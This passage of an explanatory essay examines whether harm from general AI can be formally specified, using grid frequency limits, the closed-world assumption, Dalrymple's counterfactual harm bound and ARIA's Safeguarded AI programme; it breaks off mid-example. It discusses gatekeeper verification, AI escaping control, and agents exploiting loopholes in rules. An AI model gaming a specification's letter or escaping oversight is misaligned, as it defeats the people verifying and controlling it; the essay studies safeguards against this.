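# Can harm from general AI be specified in advance? Engineering precedent and the objection from open-ended hazards

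## What it means to specify harm, and what a closed world is

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety that seek a quantitative guarantee about how an AI system will behave, much as regulators expect for an aircraft or a reactor. Such a guarantee needs a written statement of what counts as unsafe. In the argument from engineering precedent, proponents observe that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and control engineering have long worked from such statements, and infer that people can specify harm for AI too, without first writing down everything humans value. Critics raise the open-endedness objection that those fields deal with machines of known function in known surroundings, whereas no list fixed in advance can cover the hazards of a general AI.

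Two systems stand near opposite ends of this dispute. One is an AI that balances an electricity grid. Generation has to match demand every second, and in Great Britain the National Energy System Operator (NESO) is responsible for this. NESO's *The Volta programme* sets out plans for a "Grand Optimiser" to improve the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. Giving an AI real authority over the grid would go further. Researchers on the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, who work on small devices at the edge of the grid, say that the lack of safety guarantees has kept operators from adopting AI-based methods there. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of a programme at the British research funder ARIA, put grids first among the places where a guaranteed controller might be shown to work. Such a controller remains a proposal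 for grids. The programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration, but the agency has dropped a planned second funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

The other system is a general AI agent whose owner tells it to found and run a company. The example comes from *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm. He imagines an AI as able as Jeff Bezos, set to do what Bezos did. Byrnes's old colleagues could specify what a sensor had to do, which was to deliver a measurement at a fixed interval, with noise and drift below set limits, under given environmental conditions. A bridge designer can likewise specify how much a bridge may sway under traffic and wind. Nobody could have written such a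 specification for Bezos in 1994, when no one had yet thought of the cloud computing business that Amazon later built. Byrnes thinks the agent is worth having precisely because its owner cannot write down what it should do.

### Harm and hazard on the grid

Harm is the bad outcome itself, such as a blackout on the electricity grid or a death that follows from one. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as the sudden loss of a large power station or a grid frequency far below Britain's nominal 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation, and according to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Policy* (2020) the size of the deviation is proportional to the mismatch. Engineers seldom control harm directly, but they can control whether the system enters a state from which harm may follow. A commenter on Byrnes's post, drawing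 on the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, gives the example of a device that lightning must not strike. Its designers have to prevent the state "outside during a thunderstorm".

NESO's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* gives the British limits. In the steady state, the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. After any credible loss, such as the disconnection of a generator, it should stay between 49.2 and 50.5 hertz. The narrower band of 49.8 to 50.2 hertz used in routine operation is only an internal guideline. An older set of NESO definitions adds that, after one of the larger losses, the frequency may stay outside 49.5 to 50.5 hertz for no more than 60 seconds.

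Together, these come close to a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects of a system are acceptable. If f(t) is the frequency at time t, the specification might require that after any listed loss, 49.2 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.5 throughout, and f(t) ≥ 49.5 again within 60 seconds. Dalrymple would also require the probability of a violation to stay below a stated bound. One of his examples bounds the probability that the AI injures someone who would have escaped injury had the AI done nothing. That baseline needs care on a grid, because if nobody else is balancing the system, doing nothing also ends in a blackout, and a controller that allowed a blackout would pass.

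In "any listed loss", "listed" means on the hazard list, which contains the hazards that a safety analysis has identified and must show to be controlled. For frequency, NESO draws up this list in an annual Frequency Risk and Control Report. It sorts the events into losses of a large unit alone, losses of a large unit together with small generators that the same fault disconnects, and simultaneous events. NESO takes the probabilities of the first two kinds from outage and fault records. Simultaneous events are rare and complex, so for those it uses a statistical method and errs on the side of caution.

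An event can be on the list even if nobody acts to prevent it. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, the operator NESO reviews its policy of taking no additional action to secure the system against all simultaneous events, and asks whether that policy still gives consumers the best value. NESO has assessed these events, estimated their cost and accepted the risk of some of them, which differs from never having considered them. The report also sets part of an operating envelope, the stated conditions within which a system's safety claims hold (makers of self-driving cars call this an operational design domain). One condition is a minimum level of inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, which slows changes in frequency. The report's conclusions do not apply below this minimum, which NESO recommended lowering from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds.

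### The closed-world assumption

Lists of harms do not settle how to treat an event that appears on none of them. The same question arises with databases, and *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) named the usual answer the closed-world assumption. Under this assumption, any statement that is neither listed nor derivable from the list is treated as false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the reader concludes that it does not, although the database contains no such statement. On the open-world reading, the missing entry means only that the connection is unknown.

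Formally, let DB be the facts and rules in the database. The closed-world reading adds the negation ¬P(c) for every simple statement P(c) that does not follow from DB, and answers questions from the enlarged set. Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask which teachers do not teach B, the open-world answer is empty, because nothing in the database proves that any particular teacher does not teach B. The closed-world answer is c and d.

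With closure, a clerk recording the twelve possible pairs of teacher and student does not have to write down the eight negative ones, and in a real database the negative facts outnumber the positive by far more. But the convention assumes total knowledge of the domain, as Reiter says explicitly. A clerk who does not know whether a teaches C may not leave the entry blank, because a missing entry counts as a no. An airline meets the condition easily, since it runs the flights it lists and can decide to make the timetable complete. People who write a hazard list are in a weaker position, because they built only part of the world they are describing.

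Closure can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a database holds only the statement that pump a or pump b is faulty. The statement does not imply that a is faulty, or that b is, so closure adds that a is sound and that b is sound, and the database becomes inconsistent. Reiter proved that this cannot happen to a consistent database of Horn clauses, a restricted form that excludes such either-or statements. The restriction is harmless for timetables, but engineers often know that something in a subsystem is likely to go wrong without knowing what, and a list of definite entries cannot easily record that.

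Safety engineers make this assumption when they calculate risk as Σ pᵢcᵢ, where pᵢ and cᵢ are the estimated probability and severity of each hazard on their list. A hazard not on the list gets no safeguard of its own and adds nothing to the sum, as if its probability were zero. So even if every estimate is right, the sum is only a lower bound on the true risk, whereas a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

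Engineers do not believe that their lists are complete. AEMO, Australia's grid operator, concedes in its *2026 GPSRR* (2026), a review of power system risks, that it is "not possible to predict or control all risks". In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem (2026) published an assessment of NESO's 2025 report with a section on risks that the report had left out. The calculation still assumes a closed world, and the safety claim rests on that calculation.

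One way to handle this is to extend the list after each surprise. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026), for example, traces the British frequency report to an event on 9 August 2019 that affected over a million customers. A country can recover from an event like that, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that severe AI risks are different because nobody can wait to observe them in the wild before deciding how to mitigate them.

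The list can also be written so that it does not depend on knowing causes. Under the containment policy that National Grid (2013) described, a loss of up to 1,000 megawatts of generation, rising to 1,320 from April 2014, was allowed to move the frequency by at most 0.5 hertz. An "abnormal" loss of up to 1,320 megawatts, rising to 1,800, was allowed to lower it by up to 0.8 hertz. Losing a power station has much the same effect on frequency whether the cause is lightning, a software fault or a saboteur. A rule based on size therefore covers causes that nobody has listed, as long as the total loss stays within the limit, though two large losses at once may exceed it. This is a modest example of overapproximation, which means using a model that allows at least everything the real system can do, so that what is proved about the model also holds for the system. It works here because frequency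 responds to a single quantity that engineers can measure, the mismatch between generation and demand.

### Harms, paths and actions

People who call general AI "open-ended" may mean any of three things, and a system can be closed in one respect while open in another.

The kinds of harm are open when nobody has settled which outcomes count as bad. For the grid, the list is nearly settled: loss of supply, damaged equipment and injury. But the company could wrong its customers, staff, rivals or people who have never heard of it, and some of these wrongs may not have a name yet.

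The causal paths are open when people agree about the harm but do not know all the routes to it. In this sense the grid is less closed than it looks, because a blackout counted as a harm long before 2019, but the events that might cause one still needed an annual report afterwards. A clearer example is a machine that screens orders for synthetic DNA, one of the applications in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The machine can do little except accept or reject a sequence, and the harm to avoid is reasonably clear. Almost all the difficulty is in knowing which molecular structures lead to disease.

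The actions are open when nobody can list everything the system is able to do. A grid controller that can only raise or lower the output of named plants has a short list of actions, however sophisticated its software. If the same software had an internet connection and a purchasing account, nobody could list all its actions. The company's agent has open actions from the start, because it can hire people, sign contracts, write programs and invent products.

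People close the list of kinds of harm by deciding what belongs on it, and that decision may be contested. Closing the list of paths to harm requires finding out how the world works. The list of actions is the only one a designer can close by fiat, by removing the system's means of doing anything else, but this also gives up whatever useful things the system could have done with those means. The three lists are connected, because each new action may open new paths to a harm already listed.

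Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, captures part of this distinction by separating the closed-world assumption from what he calls domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals that exist. If a hazard analysis includes both a software update and a blackout but omits an existing route from one to the other, the closed-world assumption fails. A new kind of harm, or an action that nobody had conceived, breaks domain closure as well, because it is missing from the vocabulary and no analyst could have asked about it.

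### Narrow specifications and wide models

Dalrymple and colleagues build GS AI from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its surroundings; for the grid, it would describe how instructions to power stations affect the frequency. The safety specification defines which of those changes are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. Its result may be a formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right value as computation increases. These results hold only relative to the model, so the definition of GS AI also requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, with overapproximation where feasible. Because the model may still be wrong, they recommend a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether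 the model's assumptions still hold and triggers a fallback if they do not.

The same paper gives a formula for how errors in the model weaken a proof's guarantee. If a proof covers n steps of operation and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, that is about 90 per cent. This figure is only as reliable as the estimate of ε. A grid operator can estimate ε from outage records, but it is hard to see what records a company could use if it is doing a kind of business that nobody has done before.

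Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much they contain, from 0, no specification at all, to 7, a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". The frequency limits belong at level 3, which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. They leave open whether people prefer cheap electricity to clean electricity, or what they use it for. A controller can also satisfy these limits fully. Once it keeps the frequency in its band, it has nothing further to gain under the specification, whereas a system that has to maximise some measure of human good can always look for more. Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications generally to be fully satisfiable in this way, to reduce the pressure that optimisation would otherwise put on an imperfect definition.

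The proposal for general AI is to stay well short of level 7, which means specifying the harms to avoid and leaving the rest of human values alone. Byrnes considers a version in which the company's agent gets no instructions about how to succeed, only a list of prohibitions such as "don't break the law". He thinks it faces a dilemma. A clever agent that obeys the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the agent obeys the spirit instead, the list might as well be the single rule "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to build an agent that reliably obeys that. The dilemma is less troublesome for the grid, where the letter of the rule is a number and a meter can detect a breach. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice falls between these two cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that formalising this rule would take a very detailed world model,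 since whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the circumstances, and that people disagree about what counts as "harm" in borderline cases.

The chatbot also shows that a narrow specification may need a broad model behind it. "No human dies as a result" is short, has few disputed cases and requires no theory of the good life, but verifying it still requires a model of the ways in which the system's actions could kill someone. Dalrymple accepts this kind of requirement for AI systems with a specific task, and wants tools for modelling "all the causal pathways" by which they may cause harm. He proposes to begin with applications that are known and predictable in principle, where the main difficulty is the number of components. The grid is a fair candidate, and the company is close to the opposite. The disputed question is whether, for an AI whose actions and surroundings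 are both open, people can state in advance a limited set of harms and model the paths to them completely enough to support a guarantee, without having to encode everything they value.

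## The argument from engineering precedent and how its proponents have narrowed it

Proponents seldom set out the argument from engineering precedent step by step, but their texts support a reconstruction:

1. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and control engineering write down which states of a system are unacceptable, precisely enough to check a design against them.
2. They do so without first writing down everything that people value.
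3. The AI in question resembles the systems that those engineers certify, in whatever respects make this possible.
4. So people can specify harm for that AI, without first writing down everything that people value.

Critics mostly attack the resemblance between AI and the engineering precedents, which is closer for some AI systems than for others. The argument therefore has three versions of differing strength. In the bounded version, the AI is a single application with a fixed job, such as balancing a grid. In the piecemeal version, people write separate specifications for many such applications, which together meet a large share of the economic demand for AI. In the general version, the AI is one agent that can take on any task, like the founder of Byrnes's imaginary company.

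### Who holds which version

Dalrymple, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and their colleagues use engineering precedent to support two conclusions. The first is that regulators should hold the developers of some AI systems to standards at least as strict as the rigorous certification required for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, with the burden of proof on the developers, because these systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. Even if that is right, it does not show that any developer could meet such standards. The second conclusion is that writing safety specifications is feasible. They observe that it is routine in the design of automated controllers, and often possible for conventional software and for AI that works in a single domain. Their examples include robots that avoid collisions, drones that stay within a safe region and software for medical devices. All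 of these have a fixed job, so they support the bounded version.

In the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to argue for theoretical understanding as well as testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. But the builders of the 1870s already knew that a bridge must not collapse. They lacked knowledge of how bridges fail, so the example is a precedent for listing all the causes of a known harm, not for listing all the possible harms.

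Dalrymple made the bounded version an explicit goal of his programme. One of its three parts was to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. To do this, he proposed building a tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians model their own systems, such as power grids, epidemics or research plans, and write specifications for them. Because the claim is about all systems, one convincing counterexample would refute it.

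Dalrymple also favoured a piecemeal approach. His plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. He hoped to show that the process of building gatekeepers was a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable applications, although each application would still need its own world model and specification. The applications would not have to cover most of the economy. Using a simple game-theoretic model, Dalrymple argues that the main powers could rationally agree to use advanced AI only under such guarantees if this yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI, and if they could end the period of acute danger within 15 years. Both thresholds depend on the model's assumptions. Critics have asked what share of valuable work people could in fact specify formally. The 5 per cent threshold does not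 answer that question, because it is the share the plan needs rather than an estimate of what is achievable.

Dalrymple and colleagues add an economic reason for optimism about the piecemeal version. Once people have good specifications and verification methods, they can reuse them to check each new AI system at a much lower cost. This is plausible when the new system does a job that already has a specification, but a new job needs a new one, and applications that are safe separately may be unsafe together. An AI that runs refrigerated warehouses might shift their electricity use to the cheapest hour of the night, when the AI running the grid is relying on low demand. Dalrymple anticipated this problem and wanted models from different fields to work together, so that a lockdown in the epidemic model would change demand in the grid model. But then the specifications are no longer separate,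 and the combined model has to cover far more than any one application.

The title of a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023), suggests the general version of the argument. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the proposal as starting with simple hardware such as sensors, memory and processors, proving that each component meets its specification, and combining the components into larger systems with proofs of their own. Its near-term examples include computers that require the right credentials to log in, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a given place or for a given time. These specifications rule out certain actions, but they don't define the harms that a general agent might do with the actions it has left. Another example, a provably reliable off switch, would be useful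 even for an agent whose harms nobody can list, provided somebody notices the harm in time.

Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to the general version of the argument when they write that general-purpose assistants may need "broad definitions of harm" and that writing these by hand may be feasible. They call this "certainly challenging" and cite work that has partly attempted it. They do not argue that people can specify harm for a general agent because engineers can certify aircraft, and neither does Dalrymple in the thesis. Their paper does include three other considerations that would support the general version.

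The most interesting of these arguments, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that if AI can become dangerous enough to escape human control, it must also be possible to build a world model accurate enough for verification. In many of the worst scenarios, the AI escapes by making complicated plans and carrying them out reliably, which requires it to predict the world well. But planning and verification require different knowledge. An agent only has to predict the effects that matter to its plan, while a verifier has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, including side effects the agent never considered. The agent's knowledge may also take a form that no person can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect there may be a trade-off between how accurate a model of human behaviour is and how well people can understand it.

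They also point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that every approach relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a rival method escapes the problem, but it does not make the problem easier. Finally, they expect better AI to help with the specifications by criticising drafts or finding cases where two candidate definitions of harm conflict. That would probably expose many omissions, though people would still have to decide which definition was right in each case.

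### The scale of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues classify specifications on a scale that makes the difference between the bounded and the general version easier to see. They order the levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The grid examples are additions to their scale.

| Level | Kind of specification | Illustration from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An AI imitates past instructions, without any stated limits |
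| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions | Engineers watch trial runs and say which look safe |
| 2 | Natural language, which an opaque AI interprets | "Keep the lights on" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The frequency limits |
| 4 | Formal logic, with some concepts learned by neural networks | No hospital loses supply, where a network identifies the hospitals |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | An AI drafts limits for every power line, and engineers check each one |
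| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A definition of every way in which the grid may harm people |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Prices, emissions, the look of the landscape and all else that people care about |

Engineering precedent is strongest at level 3. A general agent would need something close to level 6, where people also write the rules by hand but the rules have to cover safety as a whole. Success at level 3 shows that people can write formal rules, but it gives little reason to think they can write all the rules that matter.

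Levels 4 and 5 might fill the gap, since AI does some of the work. At level 4, however, the learned concept is only a proxy for the real one. Suppose the network identifies hospitals by their pattern of electricity use and mistakes a small clinic for an office. A controller searching for customers to disconnect cheaply may then select the clinic because of that mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a good measure tends to stop being good when people make it a target. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when it applies to an AI that is good at optimising or planning.

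However, a specification can sometimes avoid the hardest concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues take this point from Sanjit Seshia, one of their co-authors. Nobody can formally define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so nobody can fully specify the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians. But engineers can specify that the whole car must not hit one. This is a good argument for describing harm in terms of outcomes, and it explains how a specification can be simple even if the AI inside the system is not. It shifts the difficulty to the world model, as does the rule that no human may die.

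Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications become "increasingly difficult" to create as AI systems operate in more general and open-ended settings. Their examples illustrate this. For an AI that manages a data centre, they list business agreements, legal limits on computing power and protection against intrusion, all of which people could turn into rules. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". For an AI that stabilises the climate, it requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. The paper presents some of its examples as ambitious and not yet realised, so it would be unfair to treat these as finished specifications. But the robot and climate examples leave "harm" and "health" undefined, and these are the words that most need a definition.

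### A formula for harm

Dalrymple's limit on harm relative to doing nothing shows what a formal definition might look like. In slightly simplified notation, it is

E_ω [ ∃v ∈ V : Harmed(v, AI, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, DoNothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

ω is one way everything unknown might turn out, including tomorrow's wind, the demand for electricity and which cables fail. V is the set of possible victims. Given ω and a controller, the world model computes the outcome, and "Harmed" is true or false of each person in that outcome. The expression in brackets equals 1 if, with the AI as controller, harm comes to at least one person who would have escaped it had the AI done nothing, and 0 otherwise. Its average over ω is the probability of such a case, which must be below 1 in 10,000.

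The formula compares two histories because harm cannot be identified from what actually happened alone. If a household loses power in a storm, the AI may have caused the outage, or the household may have been about to lose power anyway. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows that any definition of harm based only on the facts violates basic intuitions in some cases. It also shows that standard machine-learning algorithms, which cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their circumstances.

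Suppose engineers draw a million values of ω and simulate a day on the grid twice for each, with the same weather, demand and equipment faults in both runs. In one run the AI is in charge. In the other it does nothing, which for now means that the present control room keeps running the grid. If a woman loses power and comes to harm, the pair of runs counts as a violation only if she is unharmed in the run without the AI in charge. It still counts if the AI saves 300 other people in the same run, because the formula does not offset harms against benefits.

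Suppose 60 of the million pairs are violations. The estimated probability is then 6 in 100,000, below the limit of 10 in 100,000. A sample of only 100,000 pairs with 6 violations would give the same estimate, but at 95 per cent confidence the true figure could be as high as about 12 in 100,000, so the engineers could not claim to have met the limit. Dalrymple would prefer a proof to a sample, since a proof can cover every value of ω in the model.

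The example also shows that the formula does not specify a time period. If the limit applies to each day separately and the days are independent, the probability of at least one violation in a year could be as high as 3.6 per cent. The formula ignores severity too, so a controller with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a million people would pass, while one with a 1 in 5,000 chance of injuring a single person would fail. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a standard remedy, a "societal risk curve" that limits the frequency of accidents of each size.

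### Where the formula closes the world

These gaps are fairly easy to fill. The closed-world assumption is harder to remove, because it enters the formula in four places.

The set V contains everyone whose harm can count. If the engineers include only the grid's customers, then a repair worker, or somebody in a neighbouring country that shares a power cable with Britain, cannot count as a victim, however badly they are hurt. Reiter called this assumption domain closure. A larger V is safer, but the model must be able to track what happens to each person in it.

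The predicate "Harmed" determines which outcomes count. If it covers only death and injury, the AI can keep the frequency perfect by buying electricity at ruinous prices without any simulation recording a violation. A later version of Dalrymple's thesis replaces "Harmed" with "Injured" as its example predicate. This makes the formula easier to apply, because doctors can usually agree on whether someone is injured, but it excludes every other kind of harm.

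The simulation can include only the causes of harm that its world model represents. For example, the AI's rapid changes of instruction might wear out a turbine, or an attacker might feed the AI false readings. If the model omits wear and false readings, neither will occur in any of the million simulated pairs, or in another billion.

The fourth place is the baseline. If "do nothing" means leaving the present control room in charge, a controller that causes a blackout does not pass, but the engineers then need a model of how human operators would respond to each situation.

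The baseline also complicates the common practice of assuming the worst when engineers are unsure about a hazard. Adding extra blackouts to the run with the AI makes the test stricter, but adding the same blackouts to the baseline makes it more lenient, because more of the AI's victims would have been harmed anyway. Engineers therefore have to decide separately which assumptions are cautious in each run.

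Remote effects pose a deeper problem. If the AI keeps the lights on in a street for one minute longer, someone may leave the house a minute later, and the resulting change in traffic may put different people in accidents. In a country of millions, somebody will sooner or later have an accident that they would have escaped without the AI, even if the AI reduces the number of accidents overall. If the formula is taken literally, almost any controller would eventually fail it. Engineers can use the formula only after deciding which remote effects to leave out of the model, so it still requires part of the closed world. This is a good reason for Dalrymple's requirement that early applications should not be swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions.

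A specification for a grid controller can stop tracing effects soon after the loss of supply, since most of what people fear from the controller has happened by then, but there is no such natural cutoff for the company's agent. If "do nothing" means that nobody founds the company, every accident in its warehouses that would not otherwise have happened counts as a violation, and no large employer could keep the probability of a single injury below 1 in 10,000 for long. If the engineers respond by ignoring remote effects, they may leave out what the company does to its rivals, its suppliers' workers or its customers' habits, which are among the harms people would most want the specification to cover.

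Dalrymple and colleagues give an alternative definition that handles the baseline better. It assigns every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and adds a default, the utility people would normally expect in the circumstances. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose that a normal supply of electricity has a utility of 1, a blackout 0.2, and the default is 0.9. An AI that lets the grid fail has then caused harm, even if doing nothing would have ended just as badly, because 0.2 is below the default and competent balancing would have produced a better outcome. But someone has to specify the utilities, the default and the alternative actions for each situation. That is manageable for a grid, where "normal supply" has a fairly clear meaning, but it is hard to see what the default would be for a new kind of company.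 Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

### A narrower claim

Proponents of GS AI have since narrowed its scope in response to critics. For each context separately, they want to specify which regions of the state space (all the conditions that the system and its surroundings could be in) the system must never enter. A second specification covers what the system should achieve. Verification then becomes what control engineers call a reach-avoid problem, in which the system has to reach certain states while avoiding others. On the grid, the system might have to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping the frequency within its limits.

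Proponents also think the approach suits only some fields. The field must be scientifically well understood and its dynamics must not be chaotic, which is why their usual examples are grids and supply chains. The approach is a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless it is enough to predict the average behaviour of many people. Proponents do not offer it as a way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

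By narrowing the argument, proponents give up the general version, at least for agents that work mainly through language and dealings with people, as the company's founder would. They can still hold the piecemeal version, because they expect to apply the same method to one narrow field after another. Their position is also much easier to defend, since most of the examples of engineering precedent come from narrow fields.

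But the reasons for wanting guarantees no longer match the reasons for thinking them possible, as critics have complained. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guarantees are needed for AI systems with "a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence", but their evidence that people can write specifications comes largely from controllers and conventional software. A guarantee for the grid's controller does not directly restrain a general agent elsewhere.

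Proponents have an indirect answer, already present in Dalrymple's thesis. If narrow systems with guarantees protected power grids, computer networks and other infrastructure, a hostile general AI could do less damage. Nobody would need to specify the harms it could cause, because the specifications would cover the systems it might attack. This seems to me the right use of the bounded version, but it changes what success would mean. The list of harms to a power grid may be short, but a general AI could also harm people in ways that protecting infrastructure would not prevent, such as by deceiving them.

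### The history of ARIA's programme

ARIA (2024) announced the programme with a £3.5 million call for the first of three parts, which was to provide the mathematical languages and software for models, specifications and proofs. The second part, with £18 million, was to train AI systems to use these tools, and the third was to apply the results in industry.

The second part was also meant to be an important test. Dalrymple wanted it to produce a learned controller for a complex and significant system, with a provable bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour. In simulation, the controller was supposed to outperform controllers without a guarantee and recover better from adverse events. Success would have been good evidence for the bounded version.

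ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, were consistent with his impression. He now expected many of the abilities that the £18 million would have paid for to appear in commercial models anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the teams applying.

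The intended scope of the tools, by contrast, widened from a focus on controlling physical systems to include software, hardware, groups of interacting AI agents and even informal knowledge. Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration, to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure over the open internet. He preferred this kind of application because results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI will soon change society, and because people will need good ways to oversee AI systems that carry out long research and development projects by themselves.

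In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a second version of Dalrymple's thesis. She confirmed that the £18 million had gone to the tools and gave another reason for the change of plan. The original plan had relied on an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann judged that this consensus had become less likely to form in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The tools would be used first in cybersecurity and, as they matured, in energy, transport and medical devices.

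Ammann's example of a specification is still a limit on the probability of harm, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. She expects specifications to matter more as AI takes over finding proofs, because people will then have to put most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. But her aims for scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy are modest. She suggests that where the causes are uncertain, it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct, but a consistent model can still omit the process that causes the harm.

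The published results so far are mostly preparatory. ARIA's programme page lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. The reading list in Ammann's version of the thesis includes a 2026 paper by two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on how to combine proofs that the parts of a system are stable. One of the applied projects is on the supply of medicines. ARIA says the project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and picked out the most promising uses. None of these accounts describes a working AI controller with a guarantee against harm. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and theory and interviews are a reasonable way to begin.

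Dalrymple and Ammann do not list a failed attempt to specify harm among their reasons for changing course, so the change is not a negative result for the bounded version. But ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme in which a learned controller was to receive a provable safety bound, so the evidence that Dalrymple hoped to provide is still missing.

A verified firewall would fill that gap only partly. Its specification can mostly describe which data the firewall lets through, without defining who might be harmed or predicting how. Dalrymple himself distinguished such specifications, which relate a system's inputs to its outputs, from those that describe effects in the surrounding world. He held that input-output specifications cannot express any physical kind of safety. A firewall that met its specification would be valuable to a grid operator, but it would not settle whether anyone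 can specify the harm that an AI might do by running the grid.

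## Arguments that a general AI's harms cannot be listed in advance

Guaranteeing a grid controller would not settle the harder case of a general agent, such as the one that founds a company. Critics offer five arguments that nobody can specify such an agent's harms in advance, or verify that it avoids them. The arguments challenge different parts of a guarantee, so answering one may not answer the others.

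### A job that nobody can describe

Byrnes argues that the company's agent is valuable because nobody can say in advance what it should do. On its own, this rules out only a functional specification, a description of what the system should achieve. A safety specification may be possible without one. For example, a city can forbid drivers to hit pedestrians without knowing where each driver is going, and the law constrained Jeff Bezos without specifying how he should build Amazon.

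Byrnes has another answer to this besides the dilemma between the letter and the spirit of a rule. Engineers at his old firm could rely on a specification because they also understood how the device worked and could check that understanding against tests. Nobody has that kind of understanding of what would make an AI obey the law, and a longer rulebook would not help. The comparison with Bezos is also too generous. Human law works tolerably well despite its gaps because judges interpret it after the event, legislatures amend it, and the police can usually stop an offender.

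Tests cannot make up for the missing understanding if the agent will work in conditions unlike those of the test. A car might finish 99.99 per cent of its trips on a warm, dry indoor track and still skid off the first wet road. Byrnes expects a similar gap between any safe test of a general agent and its later work, which may last for years and change the world around it. He does not think gradual progress would close the gap. If physicists fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they learn little about it by exploding one with a tenth of the yield, unless they have a theory that connects the two yields. Bridge builders have such a theory for bridges of different sizes, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

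AI companies already write long documents about how their chatbots should respond to requests for medical advice or for help with a bioweapon. Companies have to extend these documents with each new model as capabilities improve, so the documents are not lists fixed in advance, although their growth might look like evidence that specification can keep pace with capability.

Byrnes still considers engineering standards relevant to AI. Some of his colleagues built an instrument for a spacecraft that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere, where it had to work the first time, and he thinks powerful AI will have to meet the same standard. He guesses that the specification would describe the AI's motives rather than its individual acts, but he does not know how to write it.

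His argument is most convincing about actions and causal paths. In 1994 a careful analyst could have listed "hospitals lose access to their patients' records" as a harm, but could hardly have listed one of its possible causes today, the failure of a cloud computing company that stores many hospitals' records. Because an inventive agent can find new paths to harm, we cannot hope to list them all, but a list of outcomes may last much longer.

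### What happens to a quantity that nobody listed

Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that optimisation often pushes a system towards harms that the list omits. If the objective depends on only k of n variables, the system will often set the remaining ones to extreme values, and people may care about some of those.

A small example from the grid shows how this happens. A controller has to supply 1,000 megawatt-hours over an evening from a gas plant and a hydroelectric reservoir. Gas costs £80 per megawatt-hour and hydro £5. The gas plant can produce at most 800 megawatt-hours, and the reservoir holds enough water for 600. If g and h are the amounts from gas and hydro, the controller's problem is to

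minimise 80g + 5h, subject to g + h = 1,000, 0 ≤ g ≤ 800 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 600.

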